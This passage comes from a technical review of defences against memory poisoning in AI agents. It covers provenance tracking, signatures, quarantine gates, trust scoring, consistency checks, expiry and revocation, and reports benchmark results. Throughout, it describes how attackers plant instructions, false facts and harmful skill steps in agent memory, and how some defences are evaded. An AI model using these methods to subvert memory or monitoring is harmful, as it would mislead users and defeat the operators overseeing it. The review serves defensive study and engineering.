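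Instruction files can cause a similar problem. If the agent can edit a project's instruction file and the next session loads that file as a user message, the agent's text gains the user's authority. A defender who relies on origin labels should check which label each loaded file receives and whether the agent can write to it.

Fei and colleagues propose giving the agent and the permission system different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, while the permission system receives the user's messages word for word, with a code that proves they are complete and unaltered. In 40 attacked runs with this fix, no attacker's action went through. However, the user often leaves a detail to a document, as when asking the agent to pay whatever an invoice says. If a genuine invoice and a forged one both arrive by email, they have the same channel label, so the software can tell them apart only by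 authenticating the sender.

### Keeping a record of what came from what

Inheritance works only if the software knows which sources an entry came from. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, address this by storing a list of parents with each entry, meaning the earlier entries that influenced it. Each link has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how strong the influence was. An entry's level is the worst level among its strongly linked parents:

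level(c) = max { level(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

Here c is the new entry, p is a parent and τ is the threshold for a strong link. The levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external, the least trusted). Before a sensitive action, such as sending an email or running code, the software checks the levels of the entries the action is based on.

The simplest way to set the weights is to give every entry in the model's context a weight of 1. An untrusted label then survives any number of rewrites. But one web page in the context also marks everything the agent writes next as untrusted, even text unrelated to the page. A second model can estimate the weights more precisely, but its estimates may shrink with each rewrite. Ouyang and Hou illustrate this with scripted weights that start at 0.9 and fall by 30% at each step. With τ set to 0.3, the link still counts after four rewrites (0.31) but not after five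 (0.22). If no strong parent remains, the software treats the entry as trusted. An attacker who can hide or weaken the links would get the same result.

Operators can choose stricter settings that refuse a sensitive action when the entry behind it has no recorded parent, or that count even the weakest link to an untrusted source. In scripted tests, these settings closed the three gaps Ouyang and Hou identified. They also blocked one of four legitimate tasks, which was to act on a reminder the user had saved directly.

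Louck's benchmark probably makes derivation records look weaker than they can be. The version it tested lost the link to the source whenever the agent summarized something, and then treated the summary as trusted. MemLineage's default software treats whatever the agent has just retrieved as the possible parents of the next entry, so an ordinary summary should keep its link. In a side test on three models, Louck tried a version that blocked actions when the evidence was inconclusive. It stopped every summarized attack, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded, and it blocked all the legitimate actions whose source was unclear.

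TMA-NM needs much the same information, because it cannot label a note as untrusted without a record that untrusted text went into it. Louck acknowledges that it remains difficult to work out which retrieved value a model used, especially if the model pieces the value together from several fragments. In practice, the two designs may differ more in how they handle an incomplete trace than in how they trace an entry's sources.

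MemLineage stopped all three types of attack in Ouyang and Hou's own scripted tests. In live runs with GPT-5.3-Codex, the undefended agent carried out the planted action in 5 of 20 attempts, and the agent with MemLineage never did. With so few runs, the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

They also measured how often excessive caution stops an agent from completing its task. In 13 tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted information, a rule that refused any sensitive action with untrusted text in the context blocked all 13. A finer rule checked each detail of the action separately and could replace an attacker's value with a trusted one, such as the payee on a verified bill. It blocked all the attackers' values and let the agent complete 9 of the tasks.

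### What a signature proves

Labels are of little use if someone can change them. MemLineage therefore signs each entry with its writer's key. The signature covers the entry's text, origin label and list of parents, so changing any of them invalidates the signature.

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) tests how well signatures protect an agent's memory. To sign a new entry, the server uses a secret key to compute a short code from the entry, its session and the time. When the agent later searches its memory, the software ignores any entry without a valid code. In the tests, the agent answered 15 questions about a fictional company's policies, with false policies planted in its memory. Without protection, 93% to 100% of the attacks produced the false answer. Signatures stopped every attack that wrote entries directly into the database.

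But when the false entry came from a legitimate user, the server signed it like any other, and the attacks again succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. In another test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which then wrote and signed the false entry itself. That entry was among the candidates for later questions in every trial. The signature proved only that the entry had come through the approved route and that nobody had altered it since.

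Sharma's second component limits the influence of signed entries through a vote. For each question, the software finds the 20 most relevant entries, answers five times using five randomly chosen entries each time, and keeps the majority result. If one of the 20 entries is false, it has a 25% chance of appearing in each sample. The chance that it appears in at least three of the five is

10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 0.104

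The false answer should therefore win at most 10.4% of the time, and in 450 trials it won 8.0% of the time. The limit rises to 40% with two false entries and 68% with three. This protection also takes ten model calls per question instead of one, and correct answers to ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%.

The vote depends on another model that labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither. In the experiment, each question came with a known right answer and a known false one. In a real company, that model would need some other way to tell which policy was genuine, and the company could use the same method to check the entries directly.

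Many organizations may not yet sign entries. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* places checking a signature on every read at the fourth of five maturity levels. Laundering uses tool outputs, messages between agents and consolidated memories, and the document warns that teams often let these into the store unchecked while checking what enters through the public interface.

### A clean origin and an unsafe lesson

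An entry can be wrong even when its origin is labeled correctly. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a booking confirmation, which remains authentic and traceable after someone cancels the booking. Similarly, a company's own outdated policy would pass every origin check.

Lessons that agents learn from their own work are even harder to catch this way. The refund rule from Shao and colleagues' simulation would carry a valid signature, because the agent did write it. TMA-NM would probably let the next refund through as well, because the rule affected the decision to pay, not the account. TMA-NM's final check is on where the payee's account number came from, and that could be the company's own order system.

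Some unsafe lessons never lead to a consequential action. Shao and colleagues' medical agent caused harm through advice, which TMA-NM does not try to block. Sharma's vote applies to answers, but it relies on bad entries being a small minority. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, ordinary entries caused the harm, so almost any random sample would contain entries of the same kind.

Provenance still helps a reviewer trace such a lesson back to its evidence. *ClawMMU*'s stricter rule would prevent the refund lesson from justifying a payment until the owner approved the lesson. But every useful lesson would have to wait for approval too, and the software would still need to recognize that the lesson, rather than the customer's request, had led to the refund.

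## Holding unverified entries in quarantine

Source labels don't always settle whether an entry can be trusted. Software can hold doubtful entries in quarantine, outside the live memory store. It needs rules for which entries to hold, who may release them, and what happens if nobody decides.

### The gate in front of the live store

When an agent proposes an entry, the gate can save it, reject it or hold it. Not every product can hold entries. Vectorize's *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense*, which compares OWASP's tool with Vectorize's own product, Hindsight, lists quarantine as an option that Hindsight dropped. Hindsight allows, redacts or blocks each entry, so nobody has a queue to work through, but the software has to settle every doubtful case immediately.

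The following rules are a reasonable starting point for a gate that does hold entries:

| Reason to hold the entry | Example | Who or what can release it |
|---|---|---|
| It came from outside, and the agent might act on it | A supplier's new account number, taken from an email | The user, or independent trusted sources that confirm it |
| It contradicts an entry in the live store | A different delivery address | The user, after seeing both versions |
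| It would reach other people | A new line in a team's shared notes | The owner of the shared store |
| It grants a permission | A rule that small refunds need no approval | Someone with the authority to grant it |
| A screening tool flagged it | A lesson worded like a known attack | A reviewer who can see the source text |

A learned skill also needs testing, and the operator should be able to return it to quarantine later.

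A held entry should influence nothing, so the software has to keep it out of searches, the text that loads at the start of a session, and any process that merges or summarizes entries. Moving the entry to a separate folder isn't enough if the agent can open that folder with its ordinary file tools. If the held entry is an update, the older version normally stays in force, which can be dangerous if that version is wrong. For something like a drug dose, the software should show the user both versions before the agent acts on either.

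Quarantine does not remove the source text from the current session, so an agent that has just read a hostile web page can still act on it or propose the same claim again in different words. The gate should compare each new proposal with the entries it already holds, or a reviewer could reject a claim and later fail to recognize a paraphrase of it.

The agent that proposed an entry should not be able to release it from quarantine. A second copy of the same model is also a poor reviewer, because text that misled the first may well mislead the second.

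Some held entries will never get a decision. If the software releases them automatically after a week, an attacker only has to wait. A safer default is to keep each entry inactive and delete it at a deadline, logging its source and why it was held. This will also delete some useful entries, so the agent should be able to propose them again if it needs them. If many entries reach the deadline undecided, the gate is holding more than people can review.

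### Four ways into memory

The gate has to cover every route by which an agent saves text. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four:

1. Text in the agent's context tells it to save something.
2. The agent decides that something fits a standing policy in its system prompt, such as saving important information.
3. The software condenses a long session into a summary.
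4. The agent turns a completed task into a reusable skill.

A gate that checked only for requests to remember something would miss three of these routes, because the model selects what to save in those.

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 attack cases in six classes and 2,997 harmless cases. Each attack planted an instruction in a document, email or other material that an agent read during an ordinary task. The researchers then checked whether the instruction, or a paraphrase of it, had reached memory. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Nous Research's Hermes, both running on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The last two columns show the percentage of attacks that reached memory.

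| Attack class | What the attacker achieves | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | The agent obeys an outside request to remember something | 18 | 43 |
| Conditional command insertion | An ordinary reply from the user sets off the save | 68 | 76 |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | A planted claim survives into a session summary | 45 | 85 |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false fact passes for useful knowledge | 8 | 65 |
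| False precedent insertion | The agent saves a record of a success that never happened | 32 | 73 |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A harmful step becomes part of a saved skill | Not applicable | 58 |

Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from the software around it. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save, and it condenses memory after only 2,200 characters. It also loads saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent runs a search. In a follow-up session on a related topic, entries that had reached memory changed the agent's behavior 65% of the time on Hermes and 17% on OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives a complete-attack rate of about 43% on Hermes and 5% on OpenClaw. An operator can therefore narrow what the agent may save and what loads automatically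 to cut the risk substantially before adding any screening.

The researchers also tried four existing tools for detecting or removing prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that an agent reads). PromptArmor had the best balance, catching 68% of attacks with false alarms on 1% of harmless cases. It caught 84% of attacks that contained telltale wording but only about 43% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't help. Retraining another tool, PIGuard, raised its detection rate from 38% to 48%, but also its false alarm rate from 0.3% to 5.3%.

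These tools examine incoming text, whereas Dash and colleagues recommend checking the proposed entry itself against what the agent is allowed to store, which actions it may take and which addresses it may contact. A false network policy might read like any other policy but fail this check because it sends users to an unapproved address. The MPBench results are a good reason to try this, though they don't measure how well it works.

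### Why an entry can look harmless alone

Some entries do harm only when an agent uses them for a particular task. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a note telling an agent to prioritize emails that look urgent. This is fair advice for most inboxes, but when a phishing email arrives, it leads the agent to favor the attacker's message. A reviewer who sees only the note has little reason to object. The paper cites an earlier benchmark, Agent Security Bench, in which detectors built on language models missed 66% of poisoned entries.

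Several entries can also combine to cause harm. *DriftGuard* (2026) reviews attacks that split a harmful instruction into fragments that are innocuous alone, and attacks that stay dormant until a sensitive topic comes up. Reviewers can't check every combination, since a store of 1,000 entries contains 499,500 pairs. The problem can also arise without an attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies how harmless memories from earlier tasks can affect an agent's behavior on later, unrelated ones. Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect.

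The delay also makes attacks hard to spot in logs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that planting an entry looks like a normal write and using it looks like a normal read. No single session contains evidence of both, so an investigator has to compare sessions.

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined these delays in 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks, which the colleague describes in an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation. The attacks were of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks could escape tests that judged each step separately, and their effects appeared only in later interactions. Some attacks looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next before they took effect.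 The article gives no success rates and doesn't name the models, so it is better evidence that these patterns occur than of how often they do.

An entry in quarantine can't affect the live agent, so the agent's good behavior during that time is not evidence that the entry is safe to release. A tester can learn more by running a separate copy of the agent with and without the entry, over several sessions and on tasks likely to retrieve it. A harmful entry will still pass if none of the tests creates the situation that activates it.

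### Scoring trust at writing and retrieval

Trust scoring gives each memory entry a number that determines whether the agent may save the entry and later use it. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests trust scoring on an agent that answers questions about health records and keeps past answers in a memory shared by all staff. In the attack, called MINJA, someone with ordinary access gets the agent to save a false link between two patients. A later question about one patient can then return the other's records. The research that introduced MINJA reported success rates above 70% on most datasets.

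Sunil and colleagues first checked whether the attack still worked when the store already held genuine entries. With an empty store, it succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. With six genuine entries in the store, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to 7% and 0%. The software retrieved the three entries whose wording was closest to the question. On GPT-4o-mini, the genuine entries usually crowded out the planted one. Llama still took in almost all the planted entries but followed the correct examples.

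That protection weakened as the agent read more of its memory. When the software retrieved ten entries instead of three, attack success rose to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. A planted entry that has no effect today could therefore affect the agent after someone raises the number of entries retrieved.

The earlier figures probably overstate the danger for a store with plenty of relevant history. However, Sunil and colleagues tested only one pair of patients. A new patient has no history in the store, so an attack on that patient's records might work about as well as it did against an empty store.

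One defense gives each proposed entry a trust score from 0 to 1. A guard model assesses whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the question. Other checks compare the agent's answer with the known correct answer, search for wording typical of attacks and, optionally, rerun the code in an isolated environment. The agent saves only entries that score high enough. At retrieval, the software lowers the scores of older entries, drops entries that score below a threshold, and ranks the rest by relevance and trust.

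The researchers ran the defense against 101 attack queries on two models, with very different results:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Entries proposed | 23 | 151 |
| Entries rejected | 23 | 69 |
| Highest score among rejected entries | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Entries accepted | 0 | 82 |
| Score of accepted entries | None accepted | 1.0 |
| Accepted entries that were attacks | None accepted | 54 |

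On GPT-4o-mini, the defense kept attacks out of memory by rejecting every entry, legitimate ones included. On Gemini, about two-thirds of the entries it accepted were attacks, all with a perfect score.

A different threshold would not have fixed the Gemini result. Every rejected entry scored 0.4 or less and every accepted entry scored 1.0, so any threshold between those values would have made the same decisions. For the same reason, the check at retrieval would have removed none of the 82 accepted entries. Sending mid-range scores to a human reviewer would not have helped either, because neither model produced any.

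In each run, the same model served as both agent and guard, so an argument that worked on one could work on the other. Staff in a working hospital also can't make the comparison with known correct answers, because they ask the agent when they don't have the answer. Current models may judge entries better than these two did. An operator should still test a scoring system on known attacks and known good entries before letting it decide what to save.

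### Comparing what related memories imply

Wei and colleagues' A-MemGuard judges an entry by the reasoning it leads to. It works at retrieval, when the software knows the task, and has five steps:

1. The software retrieves several entries related to the task, four in the main experiments.
2. For each entry, the model writes out how that entry bears on the task.
3. The software reduces each explanation to a chain of entities and relations, called a reasoning path.
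4. It scores how far each path diverges from the others, and sets aside any entry whose path diverges too much.
5. It saves the divergent path as a "lesson" in a separate memory. Before the agent acts, the software looks for lessons that resemble the agent's plan and, if it finds any, has the agent reconsider.

In symbols, the software keeps entry i only if

S(ρᵢ, P) ≤ τ

where ρᵢ is the entry's reasoning path, P is the full set of paths, S measures divergence and τ is the threshold. In the email example, the note about urgency would lead toward the phishing message while the other entries did not, so its path would stand out.

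The researchers tested the method against an attack that writes entries directly into memory. They used a health-record agent and a question-answering agent, each with two models and two search methods, DPR and REALM. The table shows how often the complete attack succeeded, in percent.

| Model and search method | Health records, no defense | Health records, A-MemGuard | Questions, no defense | Questions, A-MemGuard |
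|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100 | 36 | 36 | 23 |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100 | 36 | 48 | 43 |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100 | 13 | 28 | 18 |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100 | 6 | 54 | 34 |

The abstract on the ICML 2026 page for *A-MemGuard* reports a reduction in attack success of over 95%. That matches the retrieval stage of the health-record tests, where success fell from 100% to about 2% or less. But the complete attack, which is what harms a user, still succeeded more than a third of the time in two of the four health-record setups. Against an attack made through ordinary queries, A-MemGuard reduced success from about 67% to 26% on GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% on Llama.

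Accuracy on harmless tasks rose by up to 14 percentage points in some setups, but fell from 83% to 71% in one health-record setup. A correct entry can also differ from its neighbors simply because it is unusual. A note about one patient's rare allergy, for example, might be the most important entry in the batch.

A-MemGuard's comparison was more reliable when the software retrieved more entries. In one health-record setup, the complete attack succeeded 42% of the time with two retrieved entries and 4% with eight. In Sunil and colleagues' tests, which had no such comparison, retrieving more entries helped the attacker. An operator who switches A-MemGuard off should therefore also reduce the number of entries retrieved.

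Like Sharma's vote, A-MemGuard depends on most of the retrieved entries being sound. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that defeats it by filling the store with forged entries until they form the majority. The same could happen without an attacker. If an agent has learned from dozens of cases that refunds earn high ratings, those entries will be consistent with one another, and a note to be sparing with refunds will be the outlier.

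The method filters entries for one task and leaves them in the store. An operator could turn it into a quarantine by counting how often it flags each entry and moving those flagged repeatedly out of the store for review. The saved lessons also need review, because a false alarm becomes a lesson that steers the agent away from a correct action, and successor agents will load that lesson like any other entry.

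### A cascade with a limit on false alarms

*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) checks each batch of retrieved entries in up to three tiers. Tier 1 uses only records of each entry's writer, time and session, and flags batches that seem coordinated. Planted entries often share these details with each other, even when their wording looks harmless. Tier 2 uses a language model to judge each entry in the remaining batches, and flags a batch if any entry looks too suspicious. Tier 3 accepts the rest.

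In the researchers' own example, the software retrieves four entries about whether a vegan could eat a particular sandwich. One writer added three of them within four seconds, in a single session, and the fourth is a genuine definition from another source. Tier 1 calculates three measures:

- Timing: 3 of the 6 possible pairs were written close together, which gives 0.50.
- Writers: the four entries have two distinct writers, which gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.50.
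- Session: three of the four entries share one, which gives 0.75.

A formula combines these into a score of 0.91. The threshold is 0.78, so the software flags the batch without calling a model. The flag also covers the genuine definition, and someone still has to work out which entries to remove.

Tier 2 sets its threshold by a method called conformal calibration. The operator collects N batches known to be clean, has the judge score them, and chooses a threshold that few of them exceed. If later clean batches resemble the sample, then

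P(false alarm) ≤ α + 1/(N + 1)

where α is the target rate and the last term allows for the small sample. With α = 0.05 and N = 30, the limit is about 8.2%. With 200 clean batches, it would be about 5.5%. The limit doesn't depend on the judge being any good, since a poor judge simply ends up with a threshold so high that it catches little.

That happened with one of the four models tested. Mistral 7B gave so many clean entries a near-certain score that its threshold rose to the maximum and it caught nothing. Averaged over the four models, the results were:

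| Method | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 38% | Not given |
| Arrival records alone | 99% | Not given |
| Full cascade | 99% | 9.6% |

Deshmukh and Das say in their abstract that the cascade stays within the 8.2% limit, but the measured average is higher, and 23 of the 48 test setups exceeded 10%. Each setup had only 30 clean batches, so some of this is chance. The mathematical limit also covers only the judge in Tier 2. About 5% of clean batches should exceed Tier 1's separate threshold by design, so a limit for the whole cascade would be nearer 13%. Arrival records alone caught as many attacks as the full cascade, so the Tier 2 judge added almost nothing to detection in these tests.

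MemShield is designed for attacks that place at least two entries in the same batch, because a single planted entry leaves no pattern to find. When attackers disguised all three of the signals that Tier 1 uses, the cascade caught only 47% of attacks. Legitimate entries can also look coordinated. For example, an agent may save six notes within seconds, in one session, at the end of a task, so an operator needs clean samples that include such bursts.

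### What false alarms do to the queue

A screen that sounds accurate can still fill a quarantine with safe entries, because safe entries are far more common than unsafe ones. Suppose, using invented rates, that an agent proposes 10,000 entries, 1% of them unsafe. The screen catches 90% of the unsafe entries and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | 90 | 495 | 585 |
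| Let through | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 held entries, about 15%, are unsafe. At three minutes each, a reviewer would need 29 hours to read them all, and releasing the entry would be the correct decision about 85% of the time. The reviewer could easily start approving entries without reading them, a habit that many developers in Wu and colleagues' survey already reported. If the reviewer recognizes only half of the unsafe entries, the other 45 return to the live store, in addition to the 10 that the screen missed. If the software releases every held entry after a deadline, all 100 unsafe entries get in.

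With these rates, fewer false alarms would help the reviewer more than better detection. Even if the screen caught every unsafe entry, about 83% of the held entries would be safe. For half of the held entries to be unsafe, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

The detectors that Dash and colleagues tested show how much this varies between real tools. The table applies their measured rates to the same 10,000 entries, on the assumption that the tools would do as well on proposed entries as on the incoming text they examined.

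| Detector | Entries held | Share of held entries that are unsafe | Unsafe entries let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 167 | 41% | 32 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 575 | 8% | 52 |
| CommandSans | 4,507 | 1% | 48 |
| DataFilter | 5,303 | 0.4% | 77 |

PromptArmor would hold few enough entries for reviewers to check, but it would let through three times as many unsafe entries as the imaginary screen. DataFilter would be worse than holding entries at random, because the entries it held would be less likely to be unsafe.

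The share of unsafe writes is uncertain. Microsoft (2026) observed companies trying to influence what AI assistants remember and which sources they recommend, so attempts happen outside laboratories, but this doesn't establish what fraction of an ordinary agent's entries are unsafe. That fraction matters because if it were 0.1% instead of 1%, the screen in the illustration would still hold about 509 entries, and only nine would be unsafe.

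Using provenance to decide which entries to screen can shorten the queue. Suppose that outside content supplies 2,000 of the 10,000 entries and 80 of the 100 unsafe ones. Screening only those 2,000 would hold 168 entries, about 43% of them unsafe. But it would let through 28 unsafe entries, compared with 10 if every entry were screened, and those 28 would include all 20 that came from the agent's own work or its user. An operator might accept that risk for notes about formatting, but not for notes about permissions.

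False alarms also make the agent less useful. In the illustration, the gate delays 495 safe entries, and the agent works without them until someone releases them. Most of these may be about new situations, because a screen trained on past entries is likely to flag unfamiliar ones. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) varied how strictly agents admit entries, using 11 models and two benchmarks. Usefulness and risk changed nonlinearly with strictness, so a small adjustment may have a much larger effect at some settings than at others. Operators should measure usefulness and risk on their own tasks before choosing a threshold.

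The evidence used to release an entry from quarantine is still useful afterwards. *MemGuard* (2026), a separate system from A-MemGuard, stores verification results with each entry, including a confidence score and links to conflicting entries. It uses these results when it later retrieves, merges or archives the entry. This improved task success by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points over ReasoningBank, and a version that filtered entries only once gained less. The tests did not measure resistance to attack. If a check later proves unreliable, a defender can also use the stored results to find every entry it approved.

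## Setting expiry dates and enforcing revocation

An entry can be correct when it leaves quarantine and become wrong later, for example when a supplier changes banks, a manager withdraws a policy, or a developer fixes the bug that a saved workaround was meant to avoid. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) points out that systems which store successful tool calls decide whether an entry is valid only once, when they write it, and record nothing about when it stops being valid. A defender can give entries an expiry date and revoke any that turn out to be wrong before then.

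### Four ways to end an entry's influence

Words such as "expire", "forget" and "remove" can refer to four different operations:

| Operation | What the software does | Can the entry still influence the agent? | Can an investigator still read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | Stops loading the entry after a set date | Not after that date | Only if the software keeps expired entries |
| Gradual loss of trust | Lowers the entry's score as it ages | Yes, until the score falls below a cutoff | Yes |
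| Revocation | Marks the entry invalid | Yes, unless every search respects the mark | Yes |
| Deletion | Erases the record | Not from that record, though copies may survive | Not from that record |

An investigator usually wants a bad entry to stay readable after the agent has stopped using it. Revocation preserves evidence that deletion would destroy, but unlike deletion, it works only if every search filters out revoked entries.

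Operators should find out what a product's command does. Microsoft explains, for example, that Copilot can downvote an outdated memory and store a corrected one. The store may then hold both versions, and which one the agent follows depends on how the software searches them.

### How trust fades with age

A common formula for gradual loss of trust is

c(t) = c₀ · 2^(−t/h)

where c₀ is the entry's starting trust, t is its age in days and h is the half-life, the time it takes for trust to halve. Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, applies this formula to the facts saved by an agent that runs continuously for one operator, with a default half-life of 30 days. The software calculates the reduced value each time it reads a fact and leaves the stored record unchanged, so an investigator can still find a fact that has faded.

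As an illustration, suppose that an entry starts with a trust of 0.8, the half-life is 30 days, and the software ignores anything below 0.5. The entry reaches the cutoff when

0.8 · 2^(−t/30) = 0.5, so t = 30 · log₂(0.8/0.5) ≈ 20 days

An entry that starts with a score of 1.0 lasts 30 days and one that starts at 0.6 lasts 8, so any mistake in the starting score also changes how long the entry lasts. In Sunil and colleagues' test on Gemini, every planted entry that got past the defense had a perfect score. With these settings, those entries would last ten days longer than a legitimate entry that scored 0.8.

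Fading needs a cutoff to work as expiry. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system that uses age only to rank entries:

score = α · similarity + (1 − α) · recency

Recency falls from 1 toward 0 as time passes, and α is the weight on similarity. Suppose α is 0.7. A very old entry with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.63, while a brand-new entry with a similarity of 0.4 scores 0.58. The old entry ranks first no matter how old it gets.

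Fading also doesn't ensure that a correction replaces a false fact. When two facts in Springdrift share a key, the software keeps the one with higher confidence. Suppose a false fact starts at 0.9 and a correction arrives ten days later at 0.7. The false fact has faded only to 0.71, so the software keeps it. Both then fade at the same rate, so the correction's confidence stays lower and the operator has to revoke the false fact explicitly.

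Brady's deployment lasted 23 days, less than one half-life, so it gives little indication of whether 30 days is a good choice.

### How frequent use keeps an entry alive

The system in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* measures time since an entry's last use, not since its creation. Each use resets this time to zero, so expiry fails for the entries that influence behavior most.

To see how strong this effect is, suppose that an entry expires after T days without use, and that the agent uses it at random times, r times a day on average. Its average lifetime is

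(e^(rT) − 1) / r

With T set to 20 days, this gives:

| Average use | Average lifetime |
|---|---|
| Never | 20 days |
| Once a month | 28 days |
| Once a week | 115 days |
| Twice a week | 2.9 years |

An entry the agent never uses does no harm and expires on time. The refund rule from Shao and colleagues' simulation would be retrieved whenever a customer asked for a refund, so it might never expire if the agent is busy.

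*From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) proposes measuring an entry's staleness from when it was last verified. In the illustration, an entry that passed no check would then expire after 20 days, even if the agent used it every hour. The paper also proposes that the agent treat retrieved content as a hypothesis until it has checked it against the live environment.

The operator still has to decide what counts as verification. *Zengram-Lite* (2026), a memory system that runs in a web browser, has separate operations for confirming a fact, contradicting it and letting it fade. But it counts a fact as confirmed if the fact has been validated or merely "seen" again, so an agent that kept rereading its own note could make the note look better supported.

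Evidence from outside the agent's memory is safer. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* reviews earlier research on repairing stored entries and finds that repair works when a compiler, a test or a tool response supplies a signal. The improvement comes from that signal, not from the model's reflection on its own notes. But the signal has to measure the right thing. The agent learned the refund rule from high customer ratings, which also come from outside. A maximum lifetime that no automatic check can extend would at least force a person to look at such a rule eventually.

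### GitHub Copilot's 28-day limit

The facts and preferences that GitHub Copilot saves expire automatically after 28 days. GitHub (2026) announced this limit in January, when it opened the feature to all paying customers as a preview, and repeated it in March in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026).

GitHub's product documentation describes a looser rule, under which Copilot deletes an entry that has gone *unused* for 28 days, and the timer may reset whenever Copilot successfully validates and uses the entry. An entry that keeps passing its checks could therefore last indefinitely, whereas a customer who read only the announcements would expect every memory to disappear within four weeks. If every use reset the timer, an entry used about once a week would last about a year on average.

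The protection this gives depends on the check, which differs between the two kinds of entry. For a fact about a project, Copilot compares the code citations stored with it against the current branch. In an example from GitHub (2026), a version number appears in three files, and Copilot saves the rule that all three must match, citing the files. If someone later removes the number from one of them, the check will probably detect the change. But even when the numbers match, the code doesn't show that anyone requires them to.

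Copilot can't check a personal preference against code. The citations for a preference may include the user's own words, but these don't show that the user still wants the same thing. Copilot uses its "best judgment" to decide whether the preference still applies. If a user asked Copilot to skip confirmation prompts during a rushed afternoon, the model would have to work out that the request was temporary, and each wrong judgment might reset the expiry timer.

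### What happens after a store marks a policy invalid

Many memory systems keep an outdated entry and mark it invalid. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether this stops agents from acting on the entry. They examined five systems: Graphiti and Zep (which share an engine), mem0, langmem and cognee.

The researchers wrote nine scenarios, each with a revoked entry that permitted something harmful and a current policy that prohibited it. The revoked entry let a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000 in one scenario, and let the company send personal data to outside vendors in another. An agent queried the store with an ordinary question, received up to ten results in most systems, and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. It saw the text of each result but not its date or status. Nine models each faced every scenario ten times, for a total of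 810 trials per system for each defense.

There were two ways of filling the store. In the direct tests, the researchers wrote both policies in the system's own format, with the old one already marked as revoked where the format allowed it. In the plain-text tests, they supplied ordinary prose explaining that one policy had replaced the other, and the system had to work out what to revoke. Revocation failed in three ways:

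- The system never recorded it. Given plain text, cognee, langmem and mem0 stored both policies and marked the old one in none of the nine scenarios.
- The system recorded it but hid the mark. Zep marked the old policy in six scenarios, but its search results left out the status, so an application could not filter by it.
- The system recorded it and showed the mark, but returned the entry anyway. Graphiti did this by default, and mem0 did it when the researchers changed a setting so that searches included expired entries.

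The abstract claims that no system enforces revocation by default, which seems to conflict with the paper's own results for mem0. With its default setting, mem0 withheld every entry already marked as expired, and no agent took an unsafe action in the direct tests. Putting the two kinds of test side by side resolves the conflict:

| System | Direct test | Plain-text test |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned the revoked policy | Marked it in 4 of 9 scenarios |
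| mem0, default setting | Withheld the revoked policy | Marked it in none |
| mem0, expired entries included | Returned the revoked policy | Marked it in none |
| langmem | Deleted the old policy | Marked it in none |
| cognee | Deleted the old policy | Marked it in none |
| Zep | Not possible | Marked it in 6 of 9, but hid the mark |

The mem0 filter works, but only on memories that already have an expiry mark. No system enforced revocation in every case, and the paper's conclusion reflects this more accurately than its abstract. Operators using mem0 should keep the default filter and set expiry marks explicitly rather than rely on the software to detect contradictions.

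### How often agents followed the revoked policy

In the direct tests, Graphiti and the altered version of mem0 returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above its replacement in every scenario. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because the old policies tended to use more absolute wording, which similarity search favors. The ranking result rests on nine examples per system, because the choice of model does not affect the search. The researchers also wrote the policies themselves, so real policies might rank differently.

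Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (44.2% of those with Graphiti and 42.1% of those with mem0). When the software filtered out revoked entries, the number fell to zero. Turning this filter off in mem0, with the same data, made the results worse in 39 of the 81 combinations of scenario and model and better in none.

The rate of unsafe actions varied from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no clear link to a model's general ability. A more capable model would not necessarily do better, because nothing in the results showed which policy was current. Telling the agent to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate only from 43.1% to 37.2%. A filter that checked the agent's chosen action reduced it to 18.1%, but some unsafe actions still got through even though the researchers had given the filter the text of the revoked policies.

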